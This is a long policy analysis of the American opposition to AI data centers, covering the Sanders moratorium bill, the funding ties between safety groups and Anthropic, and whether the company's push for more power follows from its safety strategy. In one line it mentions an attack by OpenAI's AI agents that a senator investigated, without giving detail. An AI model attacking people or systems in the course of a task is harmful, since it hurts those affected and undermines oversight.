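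- **Noise.** Platformer also takes seriously reports that low-frequency vibrations cause insomnia and headaches. Joshi has compared these fears with ones he encountered when he worked in wind power. He came to see such beliefs as mostly a sign that a developer had treated a community badly.
- **Air and land.** Gas turbines are the main grievance in Memphis. Elsewhere people object to losing farmland, forest and the rural character of their area.
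- **Secrecy.** Local officials often negotiate with developers under nondisclosure agreements, so residents may learn little about a project until late.

Jobs are a concern both because data centers employ few people once construction ends and because many Americans expect AI to take jobs elsewhere. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the fear of AI taking jobs "a primary anxiety" behind the opposition. Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, but that doesn't show that job fears are why people oppose local data centers.

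Others see local construction as the one part of AI they can influence. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* quotes Lila Shroff of *The Atlantic*, who observes that people who can't stop Anthropic from distributing Claude can still speak at a city council meeting. Teirstein and Yoder mention "existential fears about AI" among the reasons people join local fights, along with light pollution and greenhouse gases.

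It's hard to tell how much each motive matters, but politicians' demands may be the best clue, since politicians have a strong incentive to learn what moves voters. Acton's conditions in Ohio concern labor, utility costs and energy. After visiting the site of a proposed OpenAI data center in Georgia in August, Senator Raphael Warnock called for a statewide moratorium with exceptions for projects that don't raise bills, pollute, make excessive noise or depend on secret deals. In a letter to Congress, more than 230 progressive groups asked for a national moratorium to protect "economic, environmental, climate and water security" (Mother Jones, 2026).

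None of these conditions would make AI models safer. That suggests the movement cares more about local costs than about the dangers of AI, although state politicians may think that AI safety belongs in separate laws.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York put much more emphasis on the dangers of AI. In March, Sanders's office announced their bill in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which describes the moratorium as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity".

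The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), as Sanders introduced it, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including any already under construction. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity";
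- workers share in the gains from AI, and government policies prevent it from displacing jobs;
- new data centers don't raise utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- new data centers get no government subsidies and create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject each project.

The bill's safety condition covers products only before their release, so a developer wouldn't need approval for a dangerous model that it used internally. Companies could also keep training models in existing data centers during the moratorium, and the bill sets no limit on what they can train. They would run short of new computing power, which should slow them down if Anthropic's account of how models improve is right.

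The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so American developers would find it hard to avoid the moratorium by building abroad, including in the democratic countries where Anthropic is exploring sites.

Sanders justifies the bill by quoting the people who run AI companies. Its findings cite Amodei's warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and his 2026 statement that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI down if other countries did too. They also quote Altman on the need for global regulation. Sanders uses such warnings to argue that no company should be building the data centers, whereas Anthropic publishes them to explain why careful companies should build frontier models.

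Anthropic doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the bill. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models and said the government should block or reverse the release of unsafe ones (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), which is close to the bill's first condition. But on 30 November, Amodei called pausing or halting AI's advancement "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He was writing about AI development, not data centers, but he would probably object to the moratorium for similar reasons.

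Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to Tech:NYC, a trade group that preferred Hochul's pause to the stricter bill New York's legislature passed in June. This preference shows only that the group considered the pause less harmful. OpenAI responded more directly two days after the elections, when it published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds".

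The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, rejected the federal bill outright, predicting slower internet services and the loss of hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called a moratorium "idiocy" and said it would let China move faster, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). The export ban partly addresses his concern, but China could still use chips it makes itself.

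Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, argues on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation that none of the sponsors' worries, taken seriously, leads to a halt in construction. That seems too strong, since more data centers can raise utility bills and certainly add computing power for AI. A better objection is that the moratorium's definition of a data center is too broad. It covers any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* points out that ordinary cloud data centers can also have these features.

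Supporters of a moratorium have a good argument for acting nationally. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* notes that some developers respond to local moratoriums by moving to a neighboring district with weaker protections, and that a data center in one town can raise bills across a utility's whole territory.

In March, hardly anyone expected the bill to pass. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but many of them dislike the idea, and President Trump could veto it. Support now extends beyond the left, though. In November, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a national moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Hawley has also sponsored legislation to stop data centers from raising electricity bills and opened an investigation into OpenAI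 over the summer's attack by its AI agents.

### Where Anthropic's requests collide with opponents' methods

Opponents have had much of their success in local government. Over the past year, residents have packed once-quiet municipal meetings, and a growing number of projects have lost votes on zoning or permits. Developers are increasingly suing in response. Hill County, Texas, withdrew a one-year ban on data centers in rural areas after a developer sued. In Archbald, a small Pennsylvania borough where developers want to build about 50 server warehouses, one company has sued and another has tried to make six of the seven council members withdraw from the decision.

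Anthropic's proposals for federal land and power lines would take such decisions away from local councils and state commissions, which are often the only bodies that have to listen to residents. The Sanders bill would do nearly the opposite by giving affected communities the power to reject a project. Shapiro has already moved in that direction in Pennsylvania, where developers must now get local approval before seeking state approval.

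So far this is a conflict over policy, since Anthropic isn't known to have leased any federal land. But the state pauses make federal sites more attractive to a developer that can't get a permit in Texas, although a project on federal land might still need a state air permit.

Bypassing local objections may save less time than Anthropic hoped. The Week reports that officials in Utah overrode residents to approve a giant data center, evidently the 40,000-acre Stratos Project backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary. Protests continued in the county, where Trump won nearly 80 percent of the vote, and O'Leary is now scaling the project back.

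The Trump administration may be having doubts too. After the elections, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, reportedly told CNBC, "We want communities to decide on data centers." But he also said there was plenty of room for growth, and the administration hasn't proposed giving communities a veto on federal land.

### What opponents say about Anthropic and OpenAI

Opponents usually talk about technology companies as a group. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch, which campaigned for New York's moratorium, told Teirstein and Yoder that tech executives are "real, actual villains to a lot of people". Their article names Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Altman as the executives people associate with the boom, but not Amodei. Anthropic may be less visible locally because it rents much of its computing power and builds through partners. In one survey, only 7 percent of voters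 said they trusted tech chief executives to make decisions that affect their lives, so a company is unlikely to stand out by promising to be careful.

OpenAI has had more direct contact with residents. When Warnock met people living near the company's proposed site in Georgia, he said that developers "are not operating in partnership with communities". His complaint was about the whole industry, not OpenAI's safety record.

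Climate writers are more likely to single out Anthropic because of its reputation for responsibility. Joshi writes that "Anthropic isn't the 'good one', it just pays slightly more attention to PR". He is especially annoyed that progressives urged people to leave ChatGPT for Claude, and that Anthropic then met the extra demand with the gas-powered data center in Memphis. His claim that the company has "never cared" about the environment goes further than his evidence. But he shows how such a reputation can give people who believed in it more reason to feel misled.

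### Is China behind the resistance?

Some pro-AI groups say that China is using social media to stir up the opposition. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* lists Steve DelBianco of the trade association NetChoice, the former Trump White House official Taylor Budowich, and O'Leary among those who have made such accusations. Chuck Flint, whose Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity opposes data center regulation, has asked the congressional intelligence committees to investigate. Axios doesn't mention Anthropic or OpenAI among the accusers.

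Their evidence is posts from foreign accounts, including some based in South Asia, Africa and Poland. Two Facebook pages run from Bangladesh, "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life," repeatedly carry posts criticizing data centers in those states. The Indiana page has 44,000 followers.

Pretending to be a local page is deceptive, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government is involved. None of the accounts Axios describes is based in China, and people also run pages like these to make money from advertising. Some of the posts drew on real news, such as a *New York Times* story about water problems near a Meta data center. The groups admit they can't say precisely how many posts come from China or its proxies.

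Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, says she knows the opposition is genuine because people all over the country ask her for help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA calls talk of outside agitators "lazy and insulting" to communities with real concerns. Foreign accounts may well amplify the anger online, but the people filling the council chamber in Archbald and voting for governor in Texas are residents.

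## How does this affect safety advocates who want to work with data center opponents?

Safety advocates and data center opponents now share some political allies, but they have done little together on data centers. Anthropic's support for expansion could make it harder for them to work together. Opponents may assume safety advocates are allied with the company, or suspect that its money influences them. They may not believe warnings about AI that come from the people building it. Opponents also want permits to be harder to get, while Anthropic wants them to be easier to get.

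Funding looks like the most serious problem, because many potential donors to safety groups own Anthropic shares, whose value depends partly on data centers opening on time. Advocates can probably overcome the other obstacles if they are willing to disagree with Anthropic in public.

### Where the two movements have met

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for more than a decade, has worked hard to bring safety advocates together with other critics of the industry. In January 2026, about 90 political and community leaders met at a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else would be there, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarizes a report by The Verge. The organizers excluded the AI industry.

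The institute then published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", whose signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Its principles are that humans must remain in charge of AI and that companies should answer for the effects of their technology, according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). A data center opponent could easily agree with both principles, but none of the organizations that Attack of the Fanboy names works mainly on the environment or data centers.

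Nearly 300 people came to the institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sponsors the federal moratorium bill, spoke just before Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. Both thought AI companies had too much freedom, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bannon preferred executive action because he thought Congress was too slow.

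The planned speakers that Curi (2026) lists in *Scoop* include a union president, two actors, an archbishop and the mother of a boy who died by suicide after using a chatbot, but nobody who leads a campaign against data centers. However, CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, said his constituents complain to him about data centers' noise and water use, and that he thinks these complaints reflect a deeper fear about what AI means for their children and communities.

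If Roy is right, the two movements have more in common than their demands suggest. But he is a politician interpreting his voters, and opponents' formal demands are mostly about local costs.

The bills that safety advocates support are also largely separate from the data center fight. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Another, the FRONTIER Act, is a bipartisan House bill that calls for independent evaluators of frontier models. Sanders's data center moratorium bill does combine AI safety with residents' concerns, but it is unclear how many safety groups support it.

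### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Much of the attention safety advocates received in September was due to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. He had been there for about four months, after working at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon wrote that his former colleagues "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed with him, and within days published his own call to slow down.

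Coxon objected to the race to build more powerful AI, not to data centers, and he didn't accuse Anthropic of hiding a particular danger. When WIRED asked whether the company was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet", according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter essay hostile to safety advocates.

Critics soon questioned Coxon's independence. He says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who helped spread his message. But RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) relays a report that a communications firm was trying to book an interview for him the day after his announcement. That same day, Coxon told Fox News he had not worked with any third parties. The firm also works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime safety group.

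If the report is accurate, his answer was at best incomplete. Getting help with interviews doesn't show that anyone else planned his resignation, and he gave up unvested Anthropic shares by leaving, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

Curi reported the day before the Pro-Human Assembly that Coxon would speak there in person. James Czerniawski, a critic of AI regulation, wrote in a column in The Blaze (2026) that Coxon withdrew, but didn't give a reason. KPCW and CBS News named other speakers in their reports on the event but not Coxon, which is consistent with the column but doesn't confirm it. So there is no good basis for saying that Coxon objected to appearing with Sanders or Bannon, or to Sanders's position on data centers.

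He didn't withdraw from politics altogether. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported on 5 October that he would testify that day to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI safeguards. Representatives of large AI companies were also due to appear.

### Do people see advocates and Anthropic as one group?

Some people do associate AI safety advocates with the interests of large AI companies, but the examples come mainly from opponents of AI regulation. Amuse on X claims that the groups that amplified Coxon's warning grew from "the same financial soil" as Anthropic. Others see his resignation as part of a plot to get global rules that favor the biggest companies. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) notes that people often accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or seeking regulation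 to protect itself from competitors.

Campaigners against corporate money can give a similar impression for different reasons. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes both OpenAI and Anthropic in "Big AI", a small group of companies and wealthy individuals that has given over $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. That total combines money from opposing sides. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, wants lighter regulation of AI, while Anthropic funds a group that wants stronger safeguards.

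Roy's speech suggests that a politician can tell safety advocates and AI developers apart. He wondered aloud at an event organized by a safety group whether AI executives like Amodei might "want to corner the market". His distrust of Anthropic evidently didn't stop him from working with people who share some of its worries.

Local opponents' views are much harder to determine, because no published poll seems to cover what they think of AI safety groups or whether they distinguish these groups from Anthropic. The survey in which only 7 percent of voters trusted technology chief executives didn't cover nonprofits. Many people fighting a rezoning may never have heard of the safety groups, in which case advocates would need to introduce themselves before worrying about their reputation.

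### How much do advocates depend on developers' money?

Anthropic is a major donor to Public First Action, a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards and has ties to several super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Anthropic's chief executive and staff have also given their own money.

| Donor (2026) | Recipient | Amount | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|---|
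| Anthropic, February | Public First Action | $20 million | Not for influencing federal elections |
| Anthropic, July | Public First Action | $20 million | Not for helping or opposing candidates at any level |
| Dario Amodei | Super PAC that favors AI safeguards | $1 million | None reported |
| Anthropic employees, in one quarter | Super PAC that favors AI safeguards | $2.15 million | None reported |

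Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* gives these figures for the July donation and the employees' contributions. Baeza Garcia (2026) also reports Amodei's gift in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

The restrictions on the first donation took months to become public. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described the donation in February as support for a group backing congressional candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* later revealed that Anthropic had limited the money to public education and promoting responsible AI. Transformer says the confusion probably helped Public First Action, because politicians believed it had the money to compete with Leading the Future.

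Public First Action's leader, Brad Carson, told the *New York Times* that his group had raised nearly $50 million. If that included Anthropic's first gift, the company had supplied about two-fifths of the total. The group doesn't have to follow its donor's wishes, and there is no evidence that Anthropic has told it to stay quiet about data centers. But residents who want help opposing an Anthropic site would be right to ask whether the group could help them without risking its funding from Anthropic.

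Other ties run through Anthropic's early investors. Amuse on X says that the technology investor Jaan Tallinn led the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the participants. It also lists 2025 grant recommendations from a fund associated with Tallinn:

- $516,000 for Encode AI, which helped shape California's AI legislation;
- $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute;
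- more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

The newsletter uses these figures to question the groups' independence, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing what they publish. Even the Future of Life Institute, which kept companies out of its New Orleans meeting, had early support from Tallinn and Elon Musk, according to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*. Musk's company owns the Memphis data center whose gas turbines residents are fighting. An opponent in Memphis might want to know about this early support, even though it doesn't amount to control.

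Anthropic's share offering could lead to donations much larger than all these sums. It lets employees and early investors sell their shares, and some intend to donate part of the proceeds. If they hold shares worth $100 billion and give 1 percent to safety work, that would be $1 billion, about 240 times the three groups' recommended grants for 2025. The actual amount will depend on the share price and on how many keep their promises.

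A safety group that hopes for such donations has a financial reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise. A moratorium, or even a long delay at one large site, could make them fall. This conflict of interest exists even if donors never mention data centers. There are secondhand complaints that advocates already hold back on policy for fear of hurting Anthropic, but these are too vague to show how often it happens.

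It is hard to find safety groups that publicly refuse money from Anthropic's staff or investors. One writer on AI risk turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval or become biased in its favor. Defenders of such investments usually argue that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway and that the profits can pay for safety work. Both claims may well be true, but they don't remove the conflict of interest.

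Staff also move between the developers and safety groups. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR, which studies what AI models can do. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project. Former staff bring these groups knowledge that would be hard to get otherwise, but advocates and developers often know each other as a result. These ties haven't noticeably softened Benton's or Kokotajlo's criticism. Benton has written that companies are racing to build machines much smarter than people, and that "we may not survive this".

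### Do warnings seem sincere when construction continues?

Amodei's call to slow down didn't satisfy politicians who were already critical of the industry. Common Dreams quotes Sanders, who called the statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk "not enough" and said that someone racing toward a cliff should brake instead of easing off the gas. Representative Ro Khanna of California said that Amodei "doesn't go nearly far enough" and called for companies to face civil and criminal liability.

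Juliette Kayyem, who teaches homeland security at Harvard, said of Amodei, "Cancel the IPO. Then I'll believe he's serious." Anthropic published its prospectus about six weeks later. The company had also reportedly agreed to buy 1.7 GW of gas generators the month Amodei's essay came out.

But Sanders and Khanna take the danger seriously enough to want stronger laws than Amodei proposed, so their doubts about him could bring them closer to independent safety advocates.

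The harm to advocates is greater among people who think talk of AI's dangers is marketing. Czerniawski points out in The Blaze that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld its full GPT-2 model over fears that now look exaggerated. Someone who remembers that and sees Anthropic buying power plants while warning about AI could conclude that nobody in the industry believes the warnings. Advocates who cite developers' statements as evidence are the most likely to face this suspicion.

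Individual employees face a similar problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10 percent, according to RedState. He still works there and may think he can reduce the danger more from inside the company, but that is a hard argument to make to someone trying to stop one of its data centers.

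### Can people who disagree about permits work together?

Opponents want residents to be able to block or change a project. Anthropic's 2025 proposals would have moved some of those decisions to federal agencies. An advocate who supports the proposals because careful American developers need more electricity can't also support a moratorium.

Most safety policies don't require anyone to take a side on data center expansion. A group can campaign for model testing without an opinion on zoning, though advocates who want AI to develop more slowly may welcome construction delays. Some narrower goals might also suit everyone. In mid-September, the House was due to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to protect households from higher energy costs caused by data centers. Anthropic says AI companies should pay these costs, so safety advocates could support the bill without opposing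 their allies at the company.

A coalition might still break up once one side gets an acceptable offer. If a developer agrees to pay for the grid and replace its gas turbines with cleaner power, many residents may drop their objections, even though its AI models would be no safer. If the developer instead gives independent evaluators full access to its models, safety advocates may be satisfied while residents still live with the noise and the turbines. This problem would exist even if Anthropic had never asked for faster permits.

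Safety advocates and data center opponents could agree on a package of demands in advance, as the Sanders bill tries to do. That makes it harder to win over one group by meeting only its demands, but the full package is also harder to meet and gives moderate politicians more reasons to vote no.

### How advocates disagree about Anthropic

Advocates who defend Anthropic want people who worry about AI to work on the most capable models. They argue that refusing would slow the work only slightly and leave it to people who care less about the danger. Some employees set conditions for staying, and one has written down what would make him quit, including a severe violation of the company's safety policy.

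The harshest critics call Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". They argue that these researchers sped up AI by rapidly enlarging OpenAI's GPT models and then starting a competitor, and that no later safety work could make up for the lost time. Defenders reply that such critics overvalue small delays. Who is right depends largely on how quickly other companies would have advanced without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

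The dispute is partly about what Anthropic promised. Some people believed it had a policy of not pushing the frontier forward, but employees have replied that this was an informal priority in the early years, never a commitment. People who believed there was such a policy are likely to see contracts for 15 GW of computing capacity as a betrayal, while those who expected Anthropic to compete at the frontier will see them as a normal part of that.

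Advocates can judge Anthropic and data center opponents separately. An advocate could condemn Anthropic and still think a moratorium is a poor way to make AI safer, because companies could keep training models in existing data centers. Another might think Anthropic does useful research but want local opposition to slow the whole industry.

The best argument for cooperation is that data centers seem to be an easier issue to win votes with than AI safety. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, lost a closely watched congressional primary that centered on AI safety. A few months later, 12 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported bans or moratoriums on data centers. These were very different races, and Leading the Future's affiliates had spent heavily against a safety advocate in New York, probably Bores. Still, advocates who ignore data centers may miss their best chance to reach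 people outside the AI industry. Curi reports that some of the Assembly's speakers hoped to use voters' worries about jobs, costs and the environment in future elections.

However, an advocate who joins the campaign against data centers may lose influence with developers and with politicians who want more construction. Public First Action works with both parties and could lose support in either by taking a public position on a moratorium. Some possible allies also distance themselves from safety advocates' central fear, as Bannon did when he told the Assembly, "We're not doomers."

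### Can criticism of Anthropic earn opponents' trust?

Advocates could respond to all four obstacles by criticizing Anthropic openly. This would make them harder to mistake for the company's allies and show that any financial ties haven't silenced them. Some evidence suggests that this works with politicians. Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on the dangers of AI, and he would have been less likely to cite a researcher who was defending his employer. Leaving companies out of the New Orleans meeting may also have made unions more comfortable signing the declaration, although the organizers didn't test whether the unions would have signed anyway.

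But Coxon's case also shows the limits of this approach. He gave up shares in Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and critics of AI regulation still treated him as part of a campaign that would benefit Anthropic. There is also no sign that his resignation changed what local groups thought of safety advocates, and he gave those groups no particular help with the issues they were fighting over.

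Criticism of those things would probably earn more trust. A safety group could oppose Anthropic's proposal to replace zoning hearings with a faster federal review, ask the company to make its promise on electricity prices legally binding, or demand that it publish its emissions. The group could take any of these positions without supporting a moratorium or abandoning its work on AI models. Each might annoy a donor, which would give residents some reason to believe the group is sincere. No safety group appears to have tried this in a dispute over one of Anthropic's own sites, so it is a guess that opponents would respond.

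## Does support for expansion follow from a "race to the top" on safety?

Support for expansion follows only partly from a race to the top. The race gives Anthropic a reason to want more computing power for itself, so that it stays close enough to the frontier to influence its rivals. But in *Build AI in America* the company asked for electricity for the whole US industry, which would speed up those rivals too. Justifying that request takes further arguments. Some of them are good, but Anthropic's explanation of why it stopped promising to pause weakens the overall case.

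### The argument in four premises

In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic justified the expansion by national security, prosperity and innovation. The safety argument has to be pieced together from several of the company's texts:

1. **Powerful AI is coming anyway.** In January 2026, Amodei called humanity's passage to superhuman AI "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In its 2023 essay, Anthropic was more cautious, and thought that progress might stall but probably wouldn't.
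2. **A careful developer at the frontier can shape norms and law.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company published its safety policy partly to encourage others to introduce similar ones. It hoped these would become industry standards or inform AI laws.
3. **Staying at the frontier takes computing power.** Models improve as developers train them with more computation and energy. A careful company that falls behind would lose its "ability to do safety research", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).
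4. **That computing power should be in the United States.** Anthropic argues that American leadership in AI protects national security, and that building at home secures the country's access to the most capable systems.

Someone who accepts all four premises has good reason to want Anthropic to have plenty of American computing power.

Critics have mostly attacked the first two. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei's January essay as affirming a "commitment to racing" on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. In his note *Anthropic*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the company didn't discuss anyone's incentives in the 2023 essay, although it and its funders would face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also asked why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

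Another problem with the first premise is that "coming anyway" leaves the timing open. Anthropic attributes rapid progress to the exponential growth of computation, and in 2025 it expected infrastructure to start significantly limiting American AI by 2028. The speed of progress therefore depends partly on the policies that the company wants to change. Anthropic can reasonably take that speed as given when it decides whether to build frontier models at all, but less reasonably when it asks the government to remove one of the main limits on it.

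### What happens when everyone gets more power?

A hypothetical case shows why it matters that Anthropic's request covered its rivals too. Four equally strong developers have 5 GW each, and only one is careful about safety.

| Scenario | Careful developer | Three rivals | Total | Careful developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 GW | 5 GW each | 20 GW | 25% |
| Everyone doubles | 10 GW | 10 GW each | 40 GW | 25% |
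| Only the careful developer doubles | 10 GW | 5 GW each | 25 GW | 40% |
| Only developers that meet a safety standard double, and one rival does | 10 GW | 10, 5 and 5 GW | 30 GW | 33% |

When all four developers double their capacity, the careful one is no stronger relative to its rivals, so it probably has no more influence over them. But all four can now train larger models. At the growth rate EPRI found, AI's power demand doubles in about 16 to 18 months. If electricity is the bottleneck, doubling everyone's capacity at once would make the next models arrive roughly that much sooner, and researchers and lawmakers would have that much less time to prepare.

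Real developers aren't equal, and Anthropic might win more than a quarter of the new capacity. If it took 8 of the 20 new gigawatts, it would have 13 out of 40, or about a third. But OpenAI also says it must be at the cutting edge for the sake of safety. If each company supports expansion because it expects its share of capacity to grow, they can't all be right.

Anthropic could correctly reply that governments don't write permitting rules for a single company, which makes the third scenario unrealistic. But the last scenario is realistic, because a rule can be open to every developer and still set conditions, as President Biden's order on federal sites did.

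Anthropic used to be more careful about helping its rivals. It wrote in its 2023 essay that it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research first, and began releasing models once they were closer to what the public could already use. But in 2025 it asked the government to make it easier for all its American competitors to get electricity, and therefore computation.

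The same essay describes three possible worlds. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough to make AI safe, so expansion mostly brings its benefits sooner. In the intermediate one, safety takes a lot of work, and expansion helps if it advances that work more than it increases the danger. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and more computing power for everyone brings a catastrophe closer. Anthropic said it should always act as though the pessimistic world might be real until it has enough evidence that it isn't. *Build AI in America* seems hard to reconcile with that rule, unless a larger American industry would also be easier to stop.

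### Would a lead over China leave time to slow down?

Supporters of expansion can argue that stopping would be easier if China were far behind. If Chinese developers are a year behind American ones, the Americans could spend several months on safety without losing the lead. If they are only weeks behind, any delay looks dangerous.

But a national lead is of little use to a company racing against other Americans. Suppose the four developers in the example are within two months of one another and China is a year behind them all. If the careful one stops for six months, it is still ahead of China but well behind its three American rivals. The country can use its lead only if all four stop together, and that requires a law or an agreement, which electricity does not provide.

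The first commitment in an appendix to Anthropic's current policy covers the case where Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only if there is clear evidence that "no other competitor", presumably including OpenAI and Google, will soon have such a model. It can also drop the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A US lead over China therefore isn't enough for the delay to apply, and giving every American developer more electricity makes it harder for Anthropic to lead the others.

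A lead over China might help with another commitment. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay if necessary. Such evidence is easier to get if all the competitors are American companies subject to the same rules. But American chip restrictions may do more than new power plants to keep Chinese developers behind, since China already has plenty of electricity. Anthropic supports those restrictions, which don't give its American rivals more computing power.

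### Is it safer to build in the United States?

Domestic data centers are easier for the US government to inspect, protect from spies, or shut down. If developers built in an authoritarian country instead, its government might seize the chips or steal the models. This seems to be the best safety argument for the fourth premise.

This argument applies mainly to the choice between the US and authoritarian countries. Anthropic is also exploring sites in other democracies, which have their own laws and security services. The argument matters less for rules about how companies behave. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the EU has a similar code. These rules apply to the developers wherever their servers are.

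Having data centers within reach of US law also helps only if there is a law to enforce. When *Build AI in America* came out in 2025, no federal law required developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks. Seven months later, Anthropic wrote that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Congress could still regulate data centers that are already running, but by then the companies would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them and would have more to lose from strict rules.

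### Who benefits from a shortage of power?

If construction stopped in the four-developer example, the careful company's share of computing power might shrink. Suppose it rents all its capacity from a rival, which takes back 2 GW for its own models. The careful company would then have 3 of the 20 GW, and its share would fall from 25 to 15 percent. Anthropic was in a somewhat similar position for years because one of its main suppliers was Google, a direct competitor.

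Permitting delays may also reward companies that ignore the rules, as Elon Musk's xAI appears to have done with its gas turbines near Memphis. Faster permitting would reduce that advantage, but enforcing the permit rules would also reduce it without speeding up the whole industry.

The argument was more convincing when Anthropic was small. Anthropic has since raised $65 billion in a single funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to a notice below its 2026 post. It could reportedly also afford to skip the queue for gas generators. A shortage would probably hurt new companies and university researchers more than Anthropic, which now looks like one of the richer rivals described in the argument.

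### What about safety research and users?

More computing power can allow more safety research. Anthropic argued in 2023 that researchers need large models partly to see how safety problems change as models grow. It also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models could prove it.

But safety research competes with other uses of computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the careful developer spends 10 percent of its computing power on safety and each of its three rivals spends 2 percent. Together they use 0.8 GW for safety, or 4 percent of their 20 GW. If all four double their capacity, they use 1.6 GW for safety, which is still 4 percent, while the capacity for everything else grows from 19.2 to 38.4 GW. If only the careful developer doubled its capacity, safety's share would rise to about 5 percent.

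Doubling safety research would be valuable if the problem stayed equally difficult. Anthropic believes that larger models are "qualitatively different" from smaller ones, so the problem probably gets harder as models grow. The company didn't reserve any of its 50 GW for safety research. Some safety work would happen anyway, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

Users would also benefit from cheaper and more reliable AI, and perhaps from faster medical research. These benefits are a legitimate reason to build data centers, but they don't depend on a race to the top, and a company with no interest in safety could cite them too.

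The harm from expansion falls partly on people who live near the sites. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* observes that Amodei's January essay treats humanity's survival as far more important than local environmental damage from AI infrastructure. Many people would agree, but that ranking justifies the damage only if the construction makes a catastrophe less likely, and building for all AI developers might make one more likely.

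### What did rivals copy after 2023?

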